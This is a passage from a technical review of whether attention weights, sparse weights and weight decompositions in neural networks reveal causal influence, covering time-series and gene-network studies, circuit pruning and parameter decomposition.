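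They tried three kinds of program and displayed the results as heatmaps. The first contained two unrelated pairs of variables, and the network attended mostly within each pair. In the second, $z$ determined how the program chose $a$ and $b$, while $x$ and $y$ were noisy copies of $a$ and $b$. Attention roughly reflected the independence of $\{a, x\}$ and $\{b, y\}$ given $z$. In the third, $z$ was 1 if either of two independent variables, $x$ and $y$, was 1. When the network inferred $x$, its attention weight on $y$ depended on which values were visible. This makes sense because $y$ is informative about $x$ once $z$ is known. For example, if $z$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, then $x$ must be 1.

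The heatmaps are weak evidence that attention recovers dependence from data. The network's input includes the program's text, and the line that defines $x$ as a noisy copy of $a$ contains the name "a". Attention could follow shared names without reflecting anything learned from the values. The comparison is also visual, with no score for how well the heatmaps match the true graph.

### Time series

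Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to predict the next values of several variables from their past values. Each past value was a separate token. Their Theorem 1 gives conditions under which a trained predictor reveals which past values directly cause a variable. For variable $j$ at a delay of $\ell$ steps and target variable $i$, they define

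$$H^{\ell}_{ji} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{j,t-\ell}} \log p(X_{i,t} \mid X_{<t})\right)^2\right]$$

which measures how much the whole predicted distribution of the target changes with that past value. The theorem says that a direct causal link exists if and only if $H^{\ell}_{ji}$ is greater than zero. It makes four main assumptions:

1. **Conditional exogeneity:** once the target's recorded direct causes are known, any unrecorded causes are independent of the other past values.
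2. **No instantaneous effects:** causes always come at least one time step before their effects.
3. **Lag-window coverage:** the predictor sees far enough back to include every direct cause.
4. **Faithfulness:** the data contain no accidental independences.

The proof uses the derivative as a conditional-independence test. $H^{\ell}_{ji}$ is zero exactly when the target is independent of the corresponding past value given all the other past values. Under the first three assumptions, this independence holds for every past value that isn't a direct cause, and faithfulness implies that it fails for every direct cause.

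The theorem is about the data's true distribution, so it doesn't require attention. Any predictor that fits this distribution well enough would do, and Wang and colleagues found that a convolutional network performed about as well as a deep transformer in many settings. The theorem also requires the past values to have a joint probability density, and every combination of those values within some range to be possible. Activations inside a network don't meet this requirement, because earlier ones determine later ones. So the theorem can't be used to find out which of a network's internal features influence which others.

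In practice, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which multiplies each input by a modified gradient. They averaged the absolute scores over the data and selected a fixed number of the highest-scoring past values as each target's causes. The table compares the F1 scores with those of PCMCI, a time-series relative of the PC algorithm, and VAR-LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects.

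| Simulated data | Transformer with relevance | PCMCI | VAR-LiNGAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 10 variables | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Linear, 100 variables | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| Nonlinear, 100 variables | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Linear, ten different graphs in turn, 1 million samples | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

The selection rule helps the transformer in this comparison. The true graphs had about three causes per variable, and the rule appears to have picked exactly three. PCMCI had no such limit. With 100 variables and linear effects, it found every true link, but only 10% of the links it reported were real.

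The same rule makes the tests with hidden variables hard to interpret. F1 fell from 0.95 with no hidden variables to 0.60 with ten, and Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to spurious links that the transformer learned. But the transformer still found every true link among the recorded variables, and the error counts are consistent with the rule always selecting 30 links when only about 13 were real. In that case, even a perfect ranking of the links would have scored 0.60.

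The researchers also tried using attention weights in place of relevance scores. The attention weights gave much more accurate graphs in one-layer transformers than in four-layer ones, where they revealed little about the structure. They also agreed better with the relevance scores in the one-layer models. The researchers plotted this comparison but didn't tabulate the scores. Like participants in the 2019 debate, they attribute the poor four-layer results to the mixing of information between tokens in earlier layers.

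The deeper models recovered the causal structure more accurately from relevance scores when effects were nonlinear or had long delays, so the models with the most readable attention were not the best at these harder tasks.

When the researchers raised each input by one standard deviation, the average change in the prediction correlated strongly with that input's relevance score. This supports reading the scores as a measure of each input's effect on the network's output. Concluding that an input also causes the target in the world still requires the four assumptions.

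### Attention as a system of equations

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, combined attention with independence tests. They start from a linear structural equation model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise:

$$X = GX + \Lambda U, \qquad \text{so} \qquad X = (I-G)^{-1}\Lambda\, U$$

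Here $G$ contains the direct effects, $U$ contains the noise terms, and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ scales each noise term. The matrix $M = (I-G)^{-1}\Lambda$ adds up the effects along all paths. If the noise terms in $U$ are independent and have variance 1, the covariance matrix of $X$ is $MM^T$.

An attention head computes $Z = AV$, where $A$ is the attention pattern and the rows of $V$ are the value vectors. If the values at different positions are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance of $Z$ between positions is $AA^T$. This has the same form as $MM^T$, so Rohekar and colleagues treat $A$ as the matrix of total effects. The correlation between two tokens is then

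$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k A_{ik} A_{jk}}{\sqrt{\sum_k A_{ik}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k A_{jk}^2}}$$

which is high when the two tokens attend to the same positions. From these correlations in the deepest layer they compute partial correlations, and they pass these to a constraint-based algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. The result is a separate graph for each text.

The conditional tests can correct some errors caused by looking only at shared attention. Suppose two positions each give a weight of 0.8 to an attention sink and 0.2 to themselves, while the sink attends only to itself. The correlation between the two positions is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, even though neither attends to the other. Their partial correlation given the sink is zero, so the algorithm correctly draws no edge between them.

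The step from these correlations to causes is much weaker. One problem is the assumption that values at different positions are uncorrelated. Rohekar and colleagues justify it by the independence of the columns of the value matrix and the central limit theorem, but that theorem is about sums tending towards a normal distribution and doesn't make the values uncorrelated. If two tokens have nearly the same vector, as repeated words might, their values are nearly the same too.

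Attention weights also can't be negative, so no entry of $AA^T$ can be negative either. A cause that lowers its effect can produce a negative covariance, which no attention pattern could match under this derivation. In a model where every token can attend to every other, softmax makes every weight positive, so no two tokens are exactly uncorrelated. Constraint-based algorithms rely on uncorrelated pairs to direct arrows, so here they would have to treat small correlations as zero.

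More fundamentally, matching a covariance matrix doesn't identify a causal mechanism, because several mechanisms can produce the same matrix, as in the three-variable chain. Rohekar and colleagues connect the attention pattern to the process that generated the text by assuming that a causal model generated each training sequence and that the network's output vector at each position uniquely represents the token there. But a network with a residual stream could preserve each token's identity without attending to any other token, so unique output vectors don't guarantee that the attention pattern has the covariances of the process that generated the text.

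The researchers tested the graphs by using them to explain predictions. The first task used a version of BERT trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For each review, they looked for a small set of words whose masking would change the classification. One baseline searched using the attention weights directly. Another also required each added word to reduce the predicted class's lead. The table gives the average number of words in the set.

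| Review length in tokens | Attention weights | Attention weights with score check | Graph-based search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.52 | 3.62 | 2.82 |
| 30 | 8.88 | 4.63 | 3.48 |
| 40 | 12.71 | 6.03 | 3.58 |
| 60 | 13.14 | 6.41 | 3.53 |

For one negative review, the graph-based search chose "bad" and "but", while each baseline combined "bad" with an irrelevant word, "pizza" or "cinema".

The second task used a model that recommends films based on those a user has already interacted with. The graph-based search found a smaller set of films than the first baseline in about 25% of sessions and a larger set in about 10%. Removing the chosen films tended to promote a film that was already near the top of the original list, which suggests the set mattered mainly for the first recommendation.

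Masking the chosen inputs changes the output, so these results are evidence about influence. They show that the graph identifies which inputs matter together better than raw attention does. But neither task has a known causal graph to compare with, so the results don't show whether the arrows are correct, either for the text or for the computation inside the network.

### Gene regulation

Biologists have also used attention to look for unknown structure, checking the results against partly known networks. Some genes produce transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. Several transformers, including Geneformer and scGPT, are trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells, with each gene as a token. The review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* reports that both models' attention matrices are used to infer which genes regulate which.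 But attention may only reflect co-expression, the tendency of two genes to be active in the same cells, which a shared regulator could produce even if neither gene regulates the other.

Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025) report favourable evidence in *scPRINT*. They trained a transformer on more than 50 million cells and averaged its attention heads to get a gene network. They compared the result in 26 cell types from kidney, retina and colon with about 90,000 known connections, mostly from published research. Their model outperformed scGPT, Geneformer and two other methods on most of these benchmarks.

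In one version, Kalfon and colleagues chose which attention heads to average by checking them against half of the known connections in one cell type per dataset. The same heads produced consistent networks in other cell types. They took the idea from work on ESM2, a transformer trained on protein sequences. The procedure is reasonable, but it uses some of the known connections to decide which attention patterns to read.

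In another test, the researchers simulated gene activity from a known network, and only their model recovered meaningful connections. They suggest that the model may have already learned these connections from real cells during training. If so, the test provides little evidence about whether attention can discover a network from new data.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, separated two questions. The first is whether attention recovers known regulatory links, and the second is whether it predicts which genes will change when an experimenter uses the gene-editing technology CRISPR to suppress or activate a particular gene.

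The main test used a line of human leukaemia cells, K562, in which experimenters had suppressed 2,024 different genes. For each suppressed gene, Kendiukhov scored all other genes by the attention between the pair in layer 13 of Geneformer, then measured how well the scores identified the genes that changed. The comparison included simple correlation and a baseline that uses only the variance of the target gene's activity. A second test used RPE1 cells from the retina. The AUCs were:

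| Score | K562 cells | RPE1 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Attention between the two genes | 0.704 | 0.747 (layer 15) |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the target gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |

The variance baseline ranks targets the same way whichever gene the experimenter suppressed, yet it does much better than either score for pairs. In K562 cells, a model that used only simple properties of the target gene had an AUC of 0.895. Adding attention lowered this by 0.0004, and adding correlation lowered it by 0.002. The test covered 559,720 gene pairs, so it would probably have detected even a small improvement. The method also detected artificial pairwise effects that Kendiukhov added to simulated data.

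Attention may still contain information about regulation. Genes with highly variable activity are easier to detect as changed, whatever the experimenter suppresses, and a real regulatory link can have little visible effect if the cell compensates. Kendiukhov found that attention did recover some known links, especially in late layers. Calculating attention separately for groups of similar cells improved recovery by up to 1.85 times. But after controlling for simple properties of gene activity, the AUC for known links fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for attention, where 0.5 is chance, and only from 0.63 to 0.62 for correlation.

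The preprint of the study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), also claimed in its full title that attention carries no regulatory signal of its own. The comparison with correlation doesn't fully support that claim. Attention matched correlation when experimenters suppressed genes in K562 cells, did better in RPE1 cells, and did worse (0.55 against 0.65) when they activated genes in K562 cells. The journal version claims only that attention adds nothing to simple gene properties when predicting the results of these experiments.

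Kendiukhov also intervened on Geneformer itself. He ranked its 324 heads by how well they recovered known links, removed the highest-ranked ones, and recalculated the AUC for predicting which genes change. Removing the top 50 heads lowered the AUC only from 0.704 to 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. He concludes that the apparently regulatory heads have no special causal role in these predictions.

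The result may partly reflect where he measured the score. The starting value of 0.704 is the score for layer 13's attention, which removing parts of later layers cannot change. This would explain why the score stayed at exactly 0.704 when he removed every head in layer 14, or the MLP in layer 15. It could also explain why removing random heads had more effect, since a random set includes heads from early layers, while the heads that best recover known links are mostly in late layers.

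## Can networks be trained or decomposed so that their weights show influence?

Ordinary training causes many of the problems with reading weights. It leaves nearly every weight nonzero and makes features overlap, so many connections between features are by-products of compression. Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by training networks with very few nonzero weights, looking for learned features with few connections between them, and splitting weight matrices into simple parts.

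### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while keeping as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. After every training step, the algorithm keeps only the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually reduces the number of entries it keeps, usually over the first half of training. A milder rule keeps about a quarter of the activations nonzero.

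When most weights are zero, the axes of the residual stream have a meaning that they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would make the weight matrices dense. Single coordinates, which the researchers call channels, therefore become plausible features.

Virtual weights become sparse too. Suppose each neuron writes to 4 of 2,048 channels and reads from 4, all chosen at random. Fewer than 1% of neuron pairs in different layers then share a channel, and the virtual weight between any other pair is exactly zero. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by one of the study's authors, argues that the main advantage of sparse weights is that they guarantee sparse interactions without interference weights.

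The researchers wrote 20 tasks that require choosing between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed task loss. It learned which neurons and channels to keep, and replaced the others with their average activations. The researchers compared a sparse model with a dense model that had the same loss on ordinary code. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections. Deleting only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

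The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP is active on both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The first neuron determines where a head in a later layer attends, and that head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head classifies the list as nested when that average is high. If this explanation is right, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should lower the average enough that the model closes the list with only one. Both errors occurred, which is good evidence for the explanation because the researchers hadn't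 used such inputs to find the circuit.

Finding the circuits still required data from each task. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers think someone could trace this circuit without task data. They doubt this is possible for the bracket circuit, whose channels have 283 connections. Components that the simplified explanation leaves out have another 1,217.

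With sparse training, we can therefore assume that a nonzero weight isn't just a by-product of compression, but not that each node represents a single concept. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Normalisation also connects every channel to everything that reads from the residual stream at the same position, so one node may still influence another without a path of weights between them.

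Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. One reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. An H100 chip does about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks and about 60 trillion otherwise.

For a given total size, fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both. However, the researchers struggled to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they don't expect to train frontier models this way.

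They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones, by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and a dense model's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

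### Testing the surviving weights one at a time

Circuits show what a group of weights does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single MLP weights on text like each model's training data. Their automated method works as follows:

1. Set one weight to zero and measure how much the model's prediction changes at each token.
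2. Give a language model the passages where the change is largest, and have it write up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short Python function of the nearby tokens.
3. Score each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule holds, then only where it doesn't.

If $L_0$ is the normal loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss when the weight is present only where rule $f$ holds, then

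$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

The inverse uses the same formula, but with the weight present only where the rule doesn't hold. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the increase is 0.0001 with the weight restored only where the rule holds, and 0.0008 with it restored only where the rule doesn't hold, the recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2. To pass, a rule must have a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and it must hold on no more than half of all tokens.

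The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a passing rule. The last column is the strictest because a weight counts only if its average score over ten new samples of text passes reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
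| Dense model, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they learned from the same text. About six times as many weights passed the strictest test in the sparse story model as in the other. Weights with larger effects passed more often, and about a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

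Some rules were precise. One weight in the Python model mattered almost only on the words "import" and "from". A neuron that seemed to detect numbers had nine nonzero input weights, and the method found separate rules for them. Some rules covered one-digit numbers, and others covered two-digit or three-digit numbers. So a label for a whole neuron can hide differences between its connections.

Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model failed the strictest test. Some of these weights may have clear roles that a rule about nearby tokens can't express, such as being active inside an open string. The rules that passed also describe only when a weight affects the output, not what it computes.

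### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

The two story models come from *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), which repeats the OpenAI experiments with two-layer models. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks. On a third, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits also looked readable, but Drori found several signs that they didn't match what the models were doing.

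One was that pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task. The original task was to continue texts such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answers to "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task took about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense task, so pruning must have created the behaviour by choosing what to delete.

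Pruning could also replace the model's mechanism with a different one. One head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. Equal attention worked only because the remaining value channels were almost inactive except on names. Individual nodes also changed roles. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the circuit.

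The most serious discrepancy between the pruned circuits and the full model was on new inputs. In prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should match the gender of the first name. Drori pruned using only prompts with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it couldn't have been relying on that shortcut. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that used only the shortcut.

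Normalisation explains part of this. Suppose the final vector has a length of 10 and a component of 1 towards the correct answer. Dividing by the length leaves 0.1. If pruning halves the useful component to 0.5 but cuts the length to 1, the result is 0.5, which is five times stronger. When Drori fixed the normalisation factors at their values in the full model, the circuits became much larger. The new circuits handled same-gender prompts better in one model but worse in another.

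Drori replaced deleted nodes with zeros, whereas the OpenAI team replaced them with their average values. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have given more accurate circuits, but they would also have been larger, with about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. The OpenAI team does not claim that its circuits are fully accurate either. In early experiments, the team found it much harder to pass a stricter test that replaces each deleted node with values it takes on other texts.

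These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. Every weight in a pruned circuit exists in the model, but the circuit computes with activations that the full model may never produce. The tests by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid this problem because they remove one weight at a time and leave the rest in place.

### Learned features with few connections

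Researchers can also look for features that make a network's existing connections sparse, without retraining it. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) does this by choosing new axes for each layer. The method first removes directions in which activations hardly vary and rescales the rest to have equal variance. For a single input, a singular value decomposition of the Jacobian to the next layer then gives the directions with the sparsest interactions. These directions differ between inputs, so the method stacks the Jacobians for many inputs and decomposes them together. It also drops directions that don't affect the next layer.

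The method worked fairly well on small networks. In networks that classified small photographs, it always needed fewer connections than principal component analysis, a standard method that uses only the variance of the activations. Keeping 25 connections between each pair of layers was enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points. The method also isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole network did. In five transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113, it always found sparser connections across the attention layer, but it found sparser connections across the MLP in only three.

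On GPT-2 small, both methods could remove 80% to 95% of connections before the loss rose by 0.1, but neither gave readable features. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect the problem is their assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which superposition violates. One advantage of the assumption is that changing the axes doesn't change what the network computes, so any sparsity in the description is a real property of the network as seen from those axes.

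Sparse autoencoders allow more features than dimensions. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on the input of an MLP and another on its output, with $k$ active features each. The training loss adds a penalty on the connections between them to the two reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j} |J_{ij}|$$

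Here $J_{ij}$ is the derivative of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$. With 32,000 features on each side, the Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. But if only 32 are active on each side, at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero, and Farnik and colleagues derived a quick formula for them. Training such a pair of autoencoders took 72 minutes in one test, about twice the 33 minutes for a single ordinary autoencoder, so the penalty added little training time.

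The penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries in the Jacobian. With a moderate $\lambda$, reconstruction got only slightly worse and the features were about as interpretable as ordinary ones. As $\lambda$ grew, reconstruction got worse almost entirely on the output side.

A sparse Jacobian doesn't guarantee a sparse computation, because derivatives describe only small changes. To test how often this matters, Farnik and colleagues lowered single features by 1, compared with a median activation of 2.5. In 97.7% of feature pairs, the derivative predicted the size of the change almost exactly. The sparsity partly reflects what the network learned, because the same method found much less in a transformer with random weights.

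Both checks have limits. The first changed one feature at a time and compared only features that were already active. The Jacobian leaves out features that would switch on, and with this type of autoencoder those features can account for much of an ablation's effect. The sparsity is also a property of the reconstructed activations, so influence that passes through the reconstruction error doesn't appear.

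Jacobian sparse autoencoders therefore ensure that an output feature depends on few input features for a given text. These connections may differ on other texts, because the Jacobian changes with the input. The method also covers only a single MLP, not attention or connections across several layers.

Sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders would partly address the last two gaps, since the virtual weight between two transcoder features is the same for every text. Training could penalise these virtual weights or allow each feature only a few incoming connections. But with many more features than dimensions, it may be impossible to choose feature directions that make every unwanted virtual weight zero, as in the copying network. A mask can set the unwanted connections to exactly zero in the transcoder, but the original model may still use them, and only interventions on the original model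 could show whether it does.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition describes the weights themselves. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^T + \Delta$$

Component $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, and the remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. The aim is to find components such that each input needs only a few.

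Braun and colleagues developed their method from two earlier ones. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) used attributions to estimate which components the network needs for a given input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method took too much memory for large models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (2025) used components of the simple form above and trained a small network to predict each one's importance $g_c$, from 0 to 1, at each token. It tested these predictions by multiplying each component by a random number between $g_c$ and 1. If the predictions are right, the model's output should hardly change.

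The ablations need to be partial and random because removing every supposedly unimportant component at once can hide the effects of components that cancel each other, as ablating both $a$ and $b$ did in the network with four numbers. Random multipliers can weaken one of the two components more than the other, which reveals the effect. A member of the parameter decomposition team made the same point in a comment on Drori's post. In a large network, one can get almost any result by choosing deletions that cancel.

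Random ablations may still miss the worst combinations. Braun and colleagues' adversarial parameter decomposition therefore also searches for the multipliers that change the output most and trains the components to withstand them. Applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method divided the model's 24 internal matrices into about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205 were needed per token.

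With all components present, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the components with an importance above zero raised the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached about 12% of the way through training. Adding the others back at random strengths lowered it to 2.84, so components labeled unimportant still contribute to the model's performance.

The adversary also did far more damage when given more search steps. The average KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack. According to the comment on Drori's post, an unrestricted adversary can break even an accurate circuit by exploiting random noise. But researchers haven't agreed when to stop the search, so what gets labeled "unimportant" depends partly on the stopping point they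 choose.

In the second layer, a query component and a key component were active on nearly every token. The product of their weights was large for short distances in several heads, which suggested that together they make these heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other query components had little effect. This confirmed the prediction from the weights and showed a function shared by several heads, which an analysis of single heads could miss.

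Multiplying components from different matrices still produces interference. The second layer uses 15 query components and 48 key components, which makes 720 pairs in each head. Even random directions overlap slightly, so most of these products will be nonzero whether or not the model uses them. For the same reason, what an early component writes to the residual stream will usually overlap with what a later one reads. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that superposition produces more interactions between activations and components than are causally important.

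For example, one query component responds strongly to most forms of "is", "was" and "seems", but it usually matters only after words such as "it" or "there", when a matching key component is active too. Even the researchers' measure of how query and key components interact depends partly on activations, since it takes its sign from their average values on text.

Parameter decomposition produces parts that add up to the network's weights, so the parts belong to the network. To the extent that the ablation tests succeed, it also shows which parts the network needs to process each input. It doesn't show which connections between parts matter.

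### Tying weight components to features

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) try to determine what each component means by learning components and activation features together. Each component shares an on-off switch with one feature, so it contributes only on tokens where that feature is active. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of both the activations and the output of the weight matrix. They use the shared switch because the ideal method, removing each component and measuring the change in every feature, would require testing far too many pairs.

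Because the method doesn't need to follow effects to the end of the network, it works on larger models. Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. For Gemma-2-2B, a language model given four texts that activated a component and one that didn't picked out the odd one 62% of the time. For components from adversarial decomposition, it was right 20% of the time, no better than chance. Adversarial decomposition was designed for whole networks, so testing it on a single matrix may understate its performance.

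Cao and colleagues' larger-scale method leaves out the ablation tests of earlier methods because those tests had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Their training switches off all inactive components together, which can hide the effects of individual components when those effects cancel out. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an inactive component is irrelevant.

To connect components, the researchers multiply the overlap of their directions by a measure of how much they are active together:

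$$\text{Interact}(c_1, c_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[g_{c_2}\, e_{c_1}\big]\;(u_{c_1} \cdot v_{c_2})$$

Here $e_{c_1}$ is how strongly the first component writes, and $g_{c_2}$ is 1 if the second is switched on and 0 otherwise. In GPT-2 small, the score linked components for detecting repeated names and for induction to a known inhibition head in the names task. The researchers checked selected links by estimating attributions and by editing the weights.

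The score has almost the same form as the expected residual attribution for transcoder features. Both scores remove interference between components that are never active together but miss inhibition.
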